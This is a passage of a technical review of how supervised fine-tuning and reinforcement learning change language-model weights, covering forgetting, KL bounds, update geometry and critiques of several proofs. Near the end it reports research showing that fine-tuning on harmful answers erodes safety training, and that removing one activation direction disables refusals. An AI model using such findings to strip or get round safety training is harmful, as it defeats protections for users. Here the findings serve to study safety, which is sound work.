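For changes in behaviour, several experiments give the source of the answers a larger role. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked why RL makes models forget less of what they could already do. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods:

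| | Trains on right answers only | Also trains against wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current model's own answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce is close to SFT, since it gives every correct answer a weight of 1 and every wrong answer a weight of 0, but it keeps sampling new answers as the model changes. It behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO, behaved like SFT. At equal accuracy on the new task, models trained with 1–0 Reinforce or GRPO, which both learn from the model's own answers, forgot less and had a smaller KL divergence from the original model than those trained with SFT or SimPO.

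This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that the baseline mattered and the source of the answers did not. But one study measured forgetting and KL divergence, and the other measured the shape of LoRA updates. Both results can hold if the shape of an update is largely unrelated to how much the model forgets.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found only a weak link between forgetting and changes in the weights. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. All methods they tested produced full-rank updates, and the sparsity of RL updates disappeared when they trained in the more precise float32 format. They didn't report angles between the updates.

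The benefit of training on a model's own answers may depend on when it generated them. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT on answers from the initial model still causes severe forgetting. SFT on answers that the current model generates at the start of each epoch, or on answers collected during an RL run, causes less. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar difference when training models to give shorter answers. Training on freshly generated answers made the model concise and preserved its accuracy, while training on a fixed set shortened its answers only modestly and substantially reduced accuracy. These results describe the models' behaviour, not which weights changed.

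Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, measured the weights and found that the source of the answers hardly affected how many of them changed. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher, so they could switch between the student's answers and the teacher's while keeping the same loss and learning rate. With Llama models, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed almost unchanged at a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 52% to 60% at 0.00005. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's answers left at least as many weights almost unchanged as training on the student's.

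Forgetting followed the same pattern. At the lower learning rate, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, and at the higher rate they fell by 11 to 14 points. The source of the answers made much less difference. This seriously challenges explanations based on on-policy data, but it doesn't fully overturn the earlier results. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs from dozens of hyperparameter settings, so a badly chosen learning rate for SFT is a less likely explanation for their results. Also, Piskorz and colleagues took teacher and student from the same model family, so the teacher's answers may have been closer to the student's own than typical SFT data is.

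In the matched comparison in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026), distillation on the model's own answers moved the weights by 0.049% and left 83% of them unchanged, while SFT on fixed data moved them by 0.83% and left 27% unchanged. The rounding formula used earlier for released models predicts that updates of these sizes would leave 89% and 21% of the weights unchanged, so the difference in update size again explains most of the difference in sparsity. Given the results of Piskorz and colleagues, the learning rate is the first thing to check as a cause of the difference in size.

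*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined activations rather than weights. It reports that SFT substantially altered the activation patterns associated with repetition and sycophancy, while reward training mostly preserved them.

The most direct evidence on the angle between the SFT and GRPO updates is still the previous section's comparison on Qwen3-4B, where the two were nearly perpendicular only when the model generated new answers during training. But this result comes from only one model, trained with LoRA.

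The four methods that Liu and colleagues compared would be a good way to check this. The SFT, RFT, RFT-B and GRPO runs already share prompts and optimizer settings, so the cosines between their final updates, along with a few repeated runs, would show at which step the update's direction departs from that of SFT. If the direction changed between SFT and RFT, the cause would be the source of the answers. A change between RFT and RFT-B would suggest that the baseline was the cause, and a change between RFT-B and GRPO would suggest that it was mainly the fresh sampling.

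## Theory: why SFT and RL might change different weights

Several theories try to explain why SFT and RL might change different weights. Most of the proofs put an upper bound on how far RL can move a model, and further assumptions are needed to draw conclusions about the direction it moves.

### The first gate: a limit on each step

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues describe three "gates" that shape an RL update. The first is a limit on how much one step changes the model's policy, meaning its probability distribution over answers. They start from an ideal target, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β sets how cautious the step is, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the new weights fit this target as well as the model can, and the step is small, then

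> KL(new policy ‖ old policy) ≤ (1 + o(1)) × KL(target ‖ old policy)

The o(1) term vanishes as the target approaches the old policy. The proof also assumes that the log-probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and that the fitting loss curves upwards in every direction the update uses.

Some RL algorithms drop the KL penalty and rely on clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio. For these algorithms, Zhu and colleagues derive a similar limit by assuming that clipping keeps every ratio within bounds. But clipping only removes the incentive to move a ratio further, and updates from other tokens can still push it out of bounds. In their run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty, the KL divergence rose steadily.

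To get from outputs to weights, they use a standard approximation for small steps:

> KL(new ‖ old) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here Δ lists the changes to all weights, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy is to each direction of change. If the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the update uses, a step with a KL divergence of at most K is at most about √(2K/μ) long.

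The approximation holds for any small step, including an SFT step. RL has a tighter limit only if its steps have a smaller K, which is plausible because RL's target reweights answers the model already gives. The limit also applies to each step separately. A thousand equal steps in one direction move the weights a thousand times as far as one step, and by the same approximation the KL divergence grows a millionfold.

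### The second gate: does the limit favour a direction?

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the first gate "does not specify where the update lands". They use the structure of the pretrained model to explain the location. They argue that a KL-limited step favours directions to which the policy is insensitive, and that the policy is sensitive to the principal directions of the pretrained matrices.

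Suppose a model has two weights with sensitivities of 100 and 1, and a step may have a KL divergence of at most 0.005. The step can then change the first weight by at most 0.01 and the second by at most 0.1. RL won't necessarily change the second weight more, even though the KL limit allows it.

The gradient may even lean the other way. F is the average of ssᵀ over the model's own answers, where s is an answer's score, ∇ log π. For any direction v of length one, the expected RL gradient g therefore satisfies

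> |v · g| ≤ √(E[A²]) × √(vᵀFv)

With standardised advantages, the first factor is at most 1. In the example, the gradient can reach 10 along the sensitive weight but only 1 along the other. An optimizer that divided the gradient by F would remove this tendency. Adam and AdamW, the usual optimizers, only rescale each weight's update separately.

The SFT gradient has no such limit, because its training answers come from outside the model. An expert answer that the model would write once in a million tries contributes almost nothing to F. A direction that mainly raises the probability of this answer can therefore look insensitive and still have a large SFT gradient. RL would almost never sample the answer, so it would get little signal in that direction. The argument is rough because answers share words and depend on the same weights, but it gives a reason, without involving principal directions,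 for SFT and RL to change weights differently.

The theorems for the second gate limit how far an update of a given size can shift a matrix's singular values or rotate its top k directions. These limits are the ones already applied to released models. The theorems also limit the change in the sum of the k largest singular values to at most k times the update's largest singular value. The rotation bound becomes useless when the gap between the kth singular value and the next one is smaller than the update.

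Suppose a matrix has singular values 10 and 5, and an update to it has a largest singular value of 0.1. The top direction can rotate by at most about 1.1°, because the sine of the angle is at most 0.1/5. An update that only raises the top singular value from 10 to 10.1 satisfies all of these bounds, even though it lies entirely along the top principal direction. The theorems therefore don't imply that RL avoids principal directions.

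The claim that RL avoids sensitive weights therefore depends on experiments. Measuring sensitivity directly would take too much compute, so Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a stand-in, citing earlier work in which disturbing these weights sharply reduced reasoning performance. That work shows the weights are important to the model, but it doesn't establish that RL updates avoid them.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL while freezing some of the weights in its linear layers. These are the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

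| Weights trained | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal half only | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Other half only | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Smallest 59% only | 56.7 | 57.8 |

Training only the principal half worked worst, which supports the theory better than the bounds do. But the gap between the two halves is only about 1.5 points, and rounding could contribute to it, because rounding hides more of the changes to large weights. This effect would also help explain why training the smallest weights did so well.

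Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a form of LoRA that starts from the principal directions. In RL, it performed no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapses to forcing RL updates into principal directions. However, PiSSA starts with larger matrices than ordinary LoRA, so the same learning rate can change their product more.

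### The third gate: rounding

The last gate is rounding in the storage format, which can account for most of the apparent sparsity in released models. Rounding would also hide equally small SFT changes.

### Rotating weights without changing the model

The most direct test of the second gate is the rotation experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, where the positions that RL changed in the two altered layers stopped matching those from an ordinary run. In an attention layer, the value matrix W_v produces the numbers that each attention head passes on, and the output matrix W_o reads them. Zhu and colleagues multiplied both by a rotation R. Attention only takes weighted averages of the values, so R passes through unchanged until the output matrix cancels it:

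> (C R)(W_o R)ᵀ = C R Rᵀ W_oᵀ = C W_oᵀ

where C is what the heads originally passed on. In one of the two layers they also reordered the attention heads. They take the lost overlap as evidence for the second gate.

But the rotated matrix W_vR has the same singular values as W_v, with the same gaps between them, and its singular vectors rotate with the coordinates. Every bound from the second gate is therefore the same before and after the intervention.

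The overlap would drop even if RL had learned exactly the same thing, because under plain gradient descent an update ΔW to the original matrix becomes ΔW R in the rotated one. If a head passes on two numbers and RL would have changed a weight for the first by 0.2, then after a 45° rotation it changes two weights, one for each number, by about 0.14 each. The head's function changes in the same way, but the set of changed positions is different.

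But AdamW rescales each entry separately, so rotating a layer can change what the model learns. Reordering the heads only moves entries around, so it doesn't change what the model learns beyond the usual randomness. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern of changes follows the pretrained weights' values rather than fixed positions in the matrix. To test whether RL learned something different after the rotation, we could multiply the rotated layer's update by Rᵀ and compute its cosine with the ordinary update. If that cosine were as high as the cosine between two ordinary runs, only the coordinates would have changed.

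### Advantages that sum to zero

A different team, Zhu and colleagues in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, asks why RL on one task interferes so little with RL on another. Their explanation starts from the GRPO advantages, which sum to zero in every group. Write Sₖ for the score of answer k, S̄ for the group's mean score and δₖ for the residual Sₖ − S̄. The gradient for a group of G answers is then

> g = (1/G) Σ AₖSₖ = S̄ × (1/G) Σ Aₖ + (1/G) Σ Aₖδₖ = (1/G) Σ Aₖδₖ

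The mean score cancels. Here is a group of four answers from a model with only two weights:

| Answer | Score | Advantage | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | (10, 2) | +1 | (0, 2) |
| Right | (11, 1) | +1 | (1, 1) |
| Wrong | (10, −1) | −1 | (0, −1) |
| Wrong | (9, −2) | −1 | (−1, −2) |

The mean score is (10, 0), which is also the gradient that SFT on all four answers would give. The GRPO gradient is (0.5, 1.5), whether we compute it from the scores or from the residuals.

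Suppose a second task has right answers with scores of (12, −1) and (11, 0), and wrong answers with scores of (9, 0) and (8, 1). The mean is again (10, 0), so SFT on all the answers gives the same gradient for both tasks, and the cosine between them is 1. GRPO cancels this shared mean and gives (1.5, −0.5) for the second task, which is perpendicular to the first task's (0.5, 1.5), so the cosine is 0.

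However, the right angle depends on the residuals we chose. If the second task's residuals were instead a tenth of the first task's, its gradient would be (0.05, 0.15). The inner product with the first gradient would be only 0.25, but the cosine would be 1.

### What the bound explains

The main theorem gives an upper bound on the expected inner product between the gradients of two tasks, i and j. Let M be the root-mean-square length of a task's expert scores, and V that of its residuals. If both are finite and the two tasks' samples are independent, the bound is MᵢMⱼ for SFT and VᵢVⱼ for GRPO.

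In the example with the shrunken residuals, V is about 1.7 for the first task and 0.17 for the second, so the bound is 0.3. The actual inner product is 0.25, close to the bound, and the gradients point in exactly the same direction. The bound holds because each GRPO gradient has an average length of at most V, and it doesn't restrict the angle between gradients. It can explain why RL gradients are short, and so why one task's step disturbs another task little, but not why gradients from different tasks are perpendicular. Short gradients also don't necessarily produce short updates, because Adam largely removes the gradient's overall scale.

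Zhu and colleagues treat the cosine separately in an appendix, with stronger assumptions. Every score in both tasks is a large shared direction plus a small residual. If γ is the largest overlap between residuals from the two tasks, relative to their squared length, and γ_in is the same quantity for different answers within a task, then

> |cosine between GRPO gradients| ≤ γG / (1 − γ_in G)

With 16 answers per group, as in their runs, this formula guarantees a cosine below 0.00001 only if γ is below about 0.0000006. If γ is 0.1, the bound exceeds 1, so every cosine satisfies it. The result therefore depends on residuals from different tasks already being almost perpendicular.

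They justify this by noting that independent random vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. But the gradients may concentrate in far fewer directions than the model has weights. If they effectively occupied ten dimensions, the cosine between two random gradients would typically be around 0.3 in magnitude. Zhu and colleagues accept that some tasks interfere, and report conflicts between RL on logic games and RL on mathematics or code.

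Their measurements don't fit a large shared direction either. They report RL scores with a length of about 0.1 and residuals of about 0.01. If the rest of each score pointed in a direction common to both tasks, scores from different tasks would have a cosine of at least 0.65, but they measured about 0.001. The means that cancel are apparently different for each task, so cancelling them can't be what makes the tasks perpendicular.

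### Fresh answers and stored answers

For answers sampled from the current model, the expected score is zero even without advantages, because the probabilities always sum to one:

> Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Training on all fresh answers with equal weight would therefore change nothing on average. As Shenfeld and colleagues note, replacing the raw reward with an advantage reduces the variance of the gradient without changing its expected direction. So when the answers are fresh, the zero-sum property mostly removes noise. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, however, does change how much different prompts count.

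With stored answers, the mean score usually isn't zero, so subtracting the baseline can change the direction a lot. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* compared GRPO on stored and fresh answers and found that the cosine with the SFT update was about 0.74 for stored answers and only 0.025 for fresh ones. This difference might seem to separate the two explanations.

However, the version with stored answers added 0.1 to every advantage, so the advantages didn't sum to zero, and it didn't divide by the standard deviation. In our group of four, the advantages become 0.6, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, and the gradient becomes (1.25, 0.75), which has a cosine of 0.86 with SFT on all four answers. Without the added 0.1, the cosine would be 0.32. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute a pure SFT gradient here, whereas they contribute nothing in ordinary GRPO. A run with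 stored answers and exactly centred advantages would show how much of the 0.74 comes from the added 0.1.

The learning rates also differed by a factor of five, but that probably isn't the main cause, since changing the SFT learning rate tenfold still left a cosine of about 0.55 between the two SFT updates. A more serious problem is that the updates from fresh-answer GRPO and DAPO had a cosine of −0.16 with each other, even though the methods are so similar. A near-zero cosine between either of them and SFT may therefore be weak evidence about how SFT and RL differ.

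### The closest policy that earns the reward

Many policies can answer every question correctly. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy.

Suppose a model gives two right answers with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and two wrong ones with 0.3 and 0.2. If we discard the wrong answers and rescale, the right ones have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Of all the policies that are always right, this one is closest to the original model, with a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. A policy that always gives the first right answer has a divergence of 0.92, and one that always gives the second has 2.30. SFT could lead to any of these policies, depending on which answers the expert wrote.

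Their proof treats RL as a repeated two-step procedure. The first step discards the wrong answers and rescales, as above, and the second finds the closest policy that the model can represent. The procedure converges to the KL-minimal solution under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many answers, each with a reward of 0 or 1.
- The model's policies form an exponential family, whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters apart from normalisation.
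- The family contains a policy that always earns the reward. (If every policy in the family gives every answer some probability, such a policy can exist only as a limit.)
- The second step is exact, or its errors have a finite sum.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the exponential-family condition. The last assumption matters too, because real RL takes a gradient step towards the rescaled distribution instead of fitting it completely. We can see the difference in the four-answer example. Give each answer its own parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ. The policy gradient then changes θ at the rate

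> π(y) × (R(y) − J)

where J is the current chance of a right answer. At the start, the first right answer's θ rises at a rate of 0.2 and the second's at only 0.05, so their ratio moves above four to one. If we continue this indefinitely in small steps, e^(−θ₁) − e^(−θ₂) stays constant while θ₁ grows without limit. θ₂ therefore levels off, and the first answer eventually gets all the probability. The final KL divergence is 0.92, not the minimal 0.69, though this is still much closer to the start than always giving the second answer.

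Plain policy gradient doesn't always find the exact minimum of KL divergence, but the broader idea that RL stays near the model's existing answers is reasonable. In the handwritten-digit experiments, SFT on labels constructed to minimise KL divergence forgot even less than RL, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. How much a model forgets therefore seems to depend more on the distribution it learns than on the algorithm.

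### Close in outputs, far apart in weights

Even the exact KL-minimal result would describe only the model's outputs, and the rotation experiment shows that the weights can change a lot while the outputs stay the same. If we pair up the numbers that each head passes on and rotate each pair by 90°, W_v and W_o each move by √2 times their own length (about 141%), and the KL divergence is exactly zero. That is far longer than any update in the collection of released models, where the largest SFT update was 29%.

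The same example shows why the first gate needs a minimum sensitivity μ. The small rotation doesn't affect the policy, so F is zero in that direction and a KL limit doesn't bound how far the weights can move along it. Assuming a minimum sensitivity only in the directions that the update uses avoids the problem, but then we need another reason why updates don't use insensitive directions. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* skips this step when it infers small, sparse updates directly from the KL-minimal result.

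### What each theory predicts

These theories make different predictions about the angle between updates:

| Explanation | SFT against RL | RL against RL on another task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained geometry steers RL away from principal directions | Different regions of each matrix, in sequential and parallel training | Same regions, at any angle |
| Advantages sum to zero | No definite angle | Small inner product; small cosine only if the residuals are nearly perpendicular |
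| RL finds the closest rewarded policy | No definite angle | No definite angle |
| RL starts from the SFT model | Nearly perpendicular in sequential training, more aligned in parallel training | No definite angle |
| Experts write answers that the model rarely samples | Further apart for unfamiliar answers than for the model's own | No definite angle |

Only the geometric theory predicts a lasting difference in where SFT and RL change the matrix. To test it, we would train both to the same update length, keep the weights in float32, and measure the share of each update that lies along the principal directions. A random update of the same length would give the chance level. If the share were the same for SFT and RL, the theory would be wrong about what separates them. The released models already provide some evidence against it, since Qi and colleagues found that the share of the update on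 the diagonal doesn't cleanly separate SFT from RL.

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that RL moves into directions that SFT left unused, but they give no derivation for it. The gradient formulas allow a second stage to continue in the direction of the first. Running RL from the base model removes the effect of the starting point, but it doesn't separate the effect of the advantages from the effect of where the answers come from.

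To find out why the SFT and RL updates are usually perpendicular, we could train a model with RL, collect its correct answers, and use them for SFT on the original model. This would repeat the digit experiment in a language model while also measuring the weights. If the SFT update were as close to the RL update as a second RL run's is, the answers SFT usually trains on would be the main reason for the right angle. If the two updates were still perpendicular but repeated RL runs gave similar updates, the advantages or the course of training would be the more likely cause.

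## Theory: does a right angle between updates mean separate functions?

In an appendix, Tang and colleagues try to prove that perpendicular updates have separate effects on a layer's output. This would give us a reason to think that the nearly right angle between SFT and RL updates matters for what the model does, which we would still need even if we knew exactly why the angle occurs.

### The proof

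For an input h, the SFT update A adds Ah to the layer's output, and the RL update B adds Bh. Tang and colleagues call these additions the knowledge signal and the skill signal. Averaged over inputs, the inner product of the two signals (their overlap) is

> E[(Ah) · (Bh)] = tr(AᵀBC), with C = E[hhᵀ]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. C describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. Tang and colleagues assume that the inputs are centred on zero and vary equally in all directions, so that C is σ² times the identity matrix. Then

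> E[(Ah) · (Bh)] = σ² × Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ

The sum is the same inner product as in the cosine formula. If the updates are perpendicular, the expected overlap is therefore zero.

The average could still be zero if large positive and negative overlaps cancel out. To rule this out, Tang and colleagues use the Hanson–Wright inequality, which limits how far an expression like hᵀAᵀBh can differ from its average when the entries of h are independent and rarely extreme. They infer that the overlap is close to zero for the vast majority of inputs, and that orthogonality "guarantees functional disentanglement in the activation space".

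The calculation of the average is correct under its assumptions, but real inputs don't meet those assumptions. The later steps wouldn't follow even if they did.

### Inputs that vary more in some directions

In the earlier pair of perpendicular updates, one copies two numbers and the other flips the sign of the second. If the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, the overlap, h₁² − h₂², averages 8. Each signal has an average squared length of 10, so the normalised overlap is 0.8, although the cosine between the updates is 0.

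Updates that are not at right angles can also have an expected overlap of zero. If the second update multiplies the second number by −9 instead of −1, the cosine between the updates is −0.62, but the expected overlap is 9 − 9 = 0.

Tang and colleagues justify the equal-variance assumption by pointing to LayerNorm, the normalisation step before many weight matrices. But normalisation rescales each input separately, so it doesn't necessarily give different coordinates the same variance. RMSNorm, the variant in Qwen2.5, gives every input the same length before applying learned gains. The inputs (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) already have the same length, but the first coordinate has variance 9 and the second has variance 1. For each of these inputs, the cosine between the two signals is exactly 0.8.

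We can correct for unequal inputs by multiplying both updates by the square root of C before taking the cosine. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) describes a similar method for compressing models, which multiplies a weight matrix by a factor computed from the layer's inputs before truncating its SVD, so that an error counts more if it changes the outputs more.

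### How unequal are the inputs in practice?

In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) measured variance in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The participation ratio is roughly the number of directions that carry the variance. It ranges from 1, when a single direction carries all the variance, to the number of dimensions, when they all carry the same amount.

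| Model and layer | Dimensions | Participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m, final | 512 | 113 |
| GPT-2 small, final | 768 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, final | 3,584 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middle | 3,584 | 1.02 |

None of these is close to equal variance. Qwen2.5-7B is the model Tang and colleagues used for SQuAD. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 directions hold 40% to 90% of the residual stream's variance in six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. If the variance were spread equally across about 5,000 directions, 30 of them would hold 0.6%.

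*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) describes the variance inside the feed-forward layers with a power law, in which the variance of the k-th strongest direction is proportional to k^(−α). For LLaMA models, α is about 1.1 to 1.3. With α = 1.2 and 3,072 dimensions, the strongest direction would hold about 22% of the variance, and the strongest tenth of the directions about 87%.

The most extreme participation ratios probably overstate the problem. A few tokens have massive activations, which *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. These tokens can dominate the variance of the residual stream, but normalisation scales their vectors to the same length as those of other tokens. In one layer of Qwen2.5-3B, *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) finds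 that a single dimension meets its explained-variance criterion, but keeping a tenth of the dimensions reproduces the tokens' directions only to a cosine of 0.73.

Tang and colleagues are right that normalisation helps, but it doesn't remove an imbalance that most tokens share. Quemy found that two directions still held 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small after normalisation.

Training may also make the strong input directions more important. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of products, each combining an output error with an input, so it tends to be largest along directions where the inputs are large. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that directions derived from a model's activations captured an unusually large share of its gradients compared with the same number of perpendicular directions. SFT and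 RL updates may therefore be strongest on the same inputs.

### Perpendicular updates with the same output

The proof can also fail when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Let a and b be perpendicular input directions and w an output direction, all of length one, and take

> A = waᵀ and B = wbᵀ

The inner product of the updates is (w · w)(a · b) = 0. Their signals are (a · h)w and (b · h)w, which lie along the same line for every input. If a · h is 2 and b · h is 3, the signals point the same way and add up to 5w. If they are 2 and −2, the signals cancel. The overlap averages zero only because the positive and negative cases balance.

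The Hanson–Wright inequality doesn't help here. With M = AᵀB and ‖M‖₂ for the largest singular value of M, it gives

> P(|overlap − average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c × min(t² / (σ⁴‖M‖²), t / (σ²‖M‖₂)))

where c is a constant, at most 1 for bell-shaped inputs. In this example both norms of M equal 1, and each signal typically has a length of about σ. A small overlap would be one below, say, 0.1σ². For that threshold, the right-hand side is at least 2 exp(−0.01), or about 1.98. No probability exceeds 1, so the inequality rules nothing out. In fact, about 78% of bell-shaped inputs give a larger overlap. Adding more dimensions to the model changes none of this, because the updates don't respond to them.

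Concentration does work for updates that spread their strength widely. If two perpendicular updates use all 3,584 directions equally, the overlap is typically only about 2% of the product of the signals' lengths. For bell-shaped inputs with equal variance, the general limit is

> typical overlap / product of typical signal lengths ≤ √(2/s)

where s is the larger of the two updates' stable ranks.

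This is why the low stable rank of RL updates matters. In Qi and colleagues' collection, ten of the twelve updates that follow SFT have average stable ranks between 11 and 27, so the strongest route in a typical matrix holds roughly 4% to 9% of the update's squared length. The share would be about 0.1% in a random update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

Still, real updates are much less extreme than the example, and a widely spread SFT update limits the overlap even if the RL update is concentrated. DeepSeekMath's updates have stable ranks of 64 for SFT and 18 for RL, which limit the overlap to about 0.18. The two RL updates in the Eurus-2 chain have stable ranks of 11 and 7, which give a much looser limit of 0.43.

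These limits assume the inputs vary equally in all directions. If they vary mainly along one direction v, even a full-rank update behaves much like a rank-one update. The signals are then mostly multiples of Av and Bv, so the angle between those two vectors determines how much the signals overlap.

A small overlap can also be large compared with the weaker signal. If the SFT signal is 15 times as long as the RL signal (the ratio of the updates themselves in DeepSeekMath) and the cosine between the two signals is −0.1, then the part of the SFT signal that directly opposes the RL signal is 1.5 times as long as the RL signal.

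### The same model with a different cosine

We can change the cosine between two updates without changing what any of the models computes. The normalisation step multiplies each input by a learned gain. If we divide one gain by 3 and multiply the matching column of every matrix that uses it by 3, the model's output stays exactly the same.

In the example with variances of 9 and 1, doing this to the first input gives both inputs a variance of 1. The two updates become

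> [3 0; 0 1] and [3 0; 0 −1]

and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. The normalised overlap of the signals was 0.8 all along, because the rescaling doesn't affect the outputs. (Rotating a layer, as in the experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, does preserve the cosine if we rotate both updates in the same way.)

Rescaling entire matrices is enough to change a cosine taken over the whole model. Attention multiplies the value matrix and the output matrix together, so tripling the value matrix and dividing the output matrix by 3 leaves their product unchanged. Suppose SFT changes one weight in each matrix by +1, while RL changes the same value weight by +1 and the same output weight by −1. The cosine between the two updates is 0 before the rescaling and 0.98 afterwards.

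The angle can still be informative about training, since developers train their models in similar coordinates and an optimizer's steps depend on those coordinates. But a right angle can't establish by itself that two updates have different functions, because we can move the cosine from 0 to 0.98 without changing any output.

### What later layers do with the signals

Even if the two signals were perpendicular for every input, the next layer could combine them. Suppose it adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0. An SFT signal of (0.8, 0) gives 0, and so does an RL signal of (0, 0.8). Together they give 0.6, so the RL update only has an effect if the SFT update is also present. Later layers can route perpendicular signals separately, as Tang and colleagues argue, but the proof doesn't show that they must.

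Functions also extend over many layers, and two updates that change no matrix in common are perpendicular. Consider a model that multiplies its input by two weights in a row, both equal to 1. SFT raises the first to 1.5, and RL raises the second to 1.5. The updates, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), are perpendicular, but each multiplies the output by 1.5. Together they multiply it by 2.25, whereas adding their separate increases would give only 2.

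In Tang and colleagues' own experiments, adding the skill vector after SFT worked much better than adding it before, which we wouldn't expect if SFT and the skill vector acted independently.

How much a signal matters also depends on its direction. Quemy shifted the final state of GPT-2 small by the same distance in different directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The average KL divergence was 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their influence on the predictions, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance. A large overlap between two signals could therefore affect the predictions less than a small overlap in another direction. So besides correcting the cosine for unequal inputs, we would have to weight the outputs by their effect on the rest of the model.

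### Looking for a safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether one kind of behaviour has its own subspace of the weights. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the aligned model, which its developers had trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They took the strongest output directions of this difference as the candidate safety subspace.

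They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. As a control, they kept only the part inside a random subspace of the same size. If the candidate subspace were specific to safety, restricting the updates to it should increase the effect of the harmful update but not of the mathematics update.

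The table gives their results for subspaces with a quarter of the available directions. Accuracy is the score on GSM8K after mathematics training. Harmfulness is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave the answers to harmful requests after harmful training.

| Model | Accuracy: before / random / safety / full update | Harmfulness: before / random / safety / full update |
| --- | --- | --- |
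| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% / 17% / 21% / 36% | 2.80 / 3.05 / 3.29 / 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% / 50% / 53% / 61% | 1.55 / 1.65 / 1.80 / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% / 63% / 64% / 72% | 1.47 / 1.50 / 1.71 / 2.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% / 23% / 24% / 30% | 1.74 / 1.91 / 2.34 / 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% / 75% / 74% / 81% | 1.30 / 1.40 / 1.56 / 2.12 |

The random and safety subspaces retained about the same share of each update's squared length, so an update's length poorly predicts its effect. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest alignment directions make both useful and harmful learning more effective.

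The two smallest models support this well. In the other three, the safety subspace clearly increased harmfulness more than the random one did, but the accuracies differed by at most one point. The safety subspace may therefore be somewhat specific to safety, though the accuracy gains are small and rounded, so they are hard to compare.

In a second test, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update inside the safety subspace. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, while accuracy fell faster. Updates orthogonal to the strongest alignment directions could therefore still damage safety, so keeping new updates orthogonal to a behaviour may not protect it.

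They also compared the subspaces of the updates themselves. The harmful update never overlapped most with the alignment update in any layer of any model. The results were similar when they used DPO for the safety training.

None of these experiments compares SFT with RL. Knowledge may also be easier to separate from skill than safety is from general ability, and a behaviour can be easier to isolate in activations than in weights. For example, Ponkshe and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a single direction from a model's activations stopped it from refusing harmful requests.

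### Interference on average

The geometric view has a better defence if we weaken the claim. Perpendicular updates may not have separate functions, but they could still interfere with each other less on average. For small updates a and b to the whole model, we can define interference as the change in loss from applying both, minus the changes from applying each alone. It is approximately aᵀHb, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If we know nothing about how the updates lie relative to H, we can average over all rotations of the pair:

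> average interference = (tr H / n) × (a · b)

where n is the number of weights. For perpendicular updates this is zero, so a right angle is a sensible reason to expect little interference when we have no other information.

Individual cases can be far from the average. If H is diagonal with entries of 100 and 1, the perpendicular updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an interference of 99. Reversing the sign of the second update gives −99.

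Unequal inputs don't overturn this defence either. For two unrelated random updates to a matrix with m outputs, the normalised overlap of the signals has a standard deviation of about

> 1 / √(m × participation ratio)

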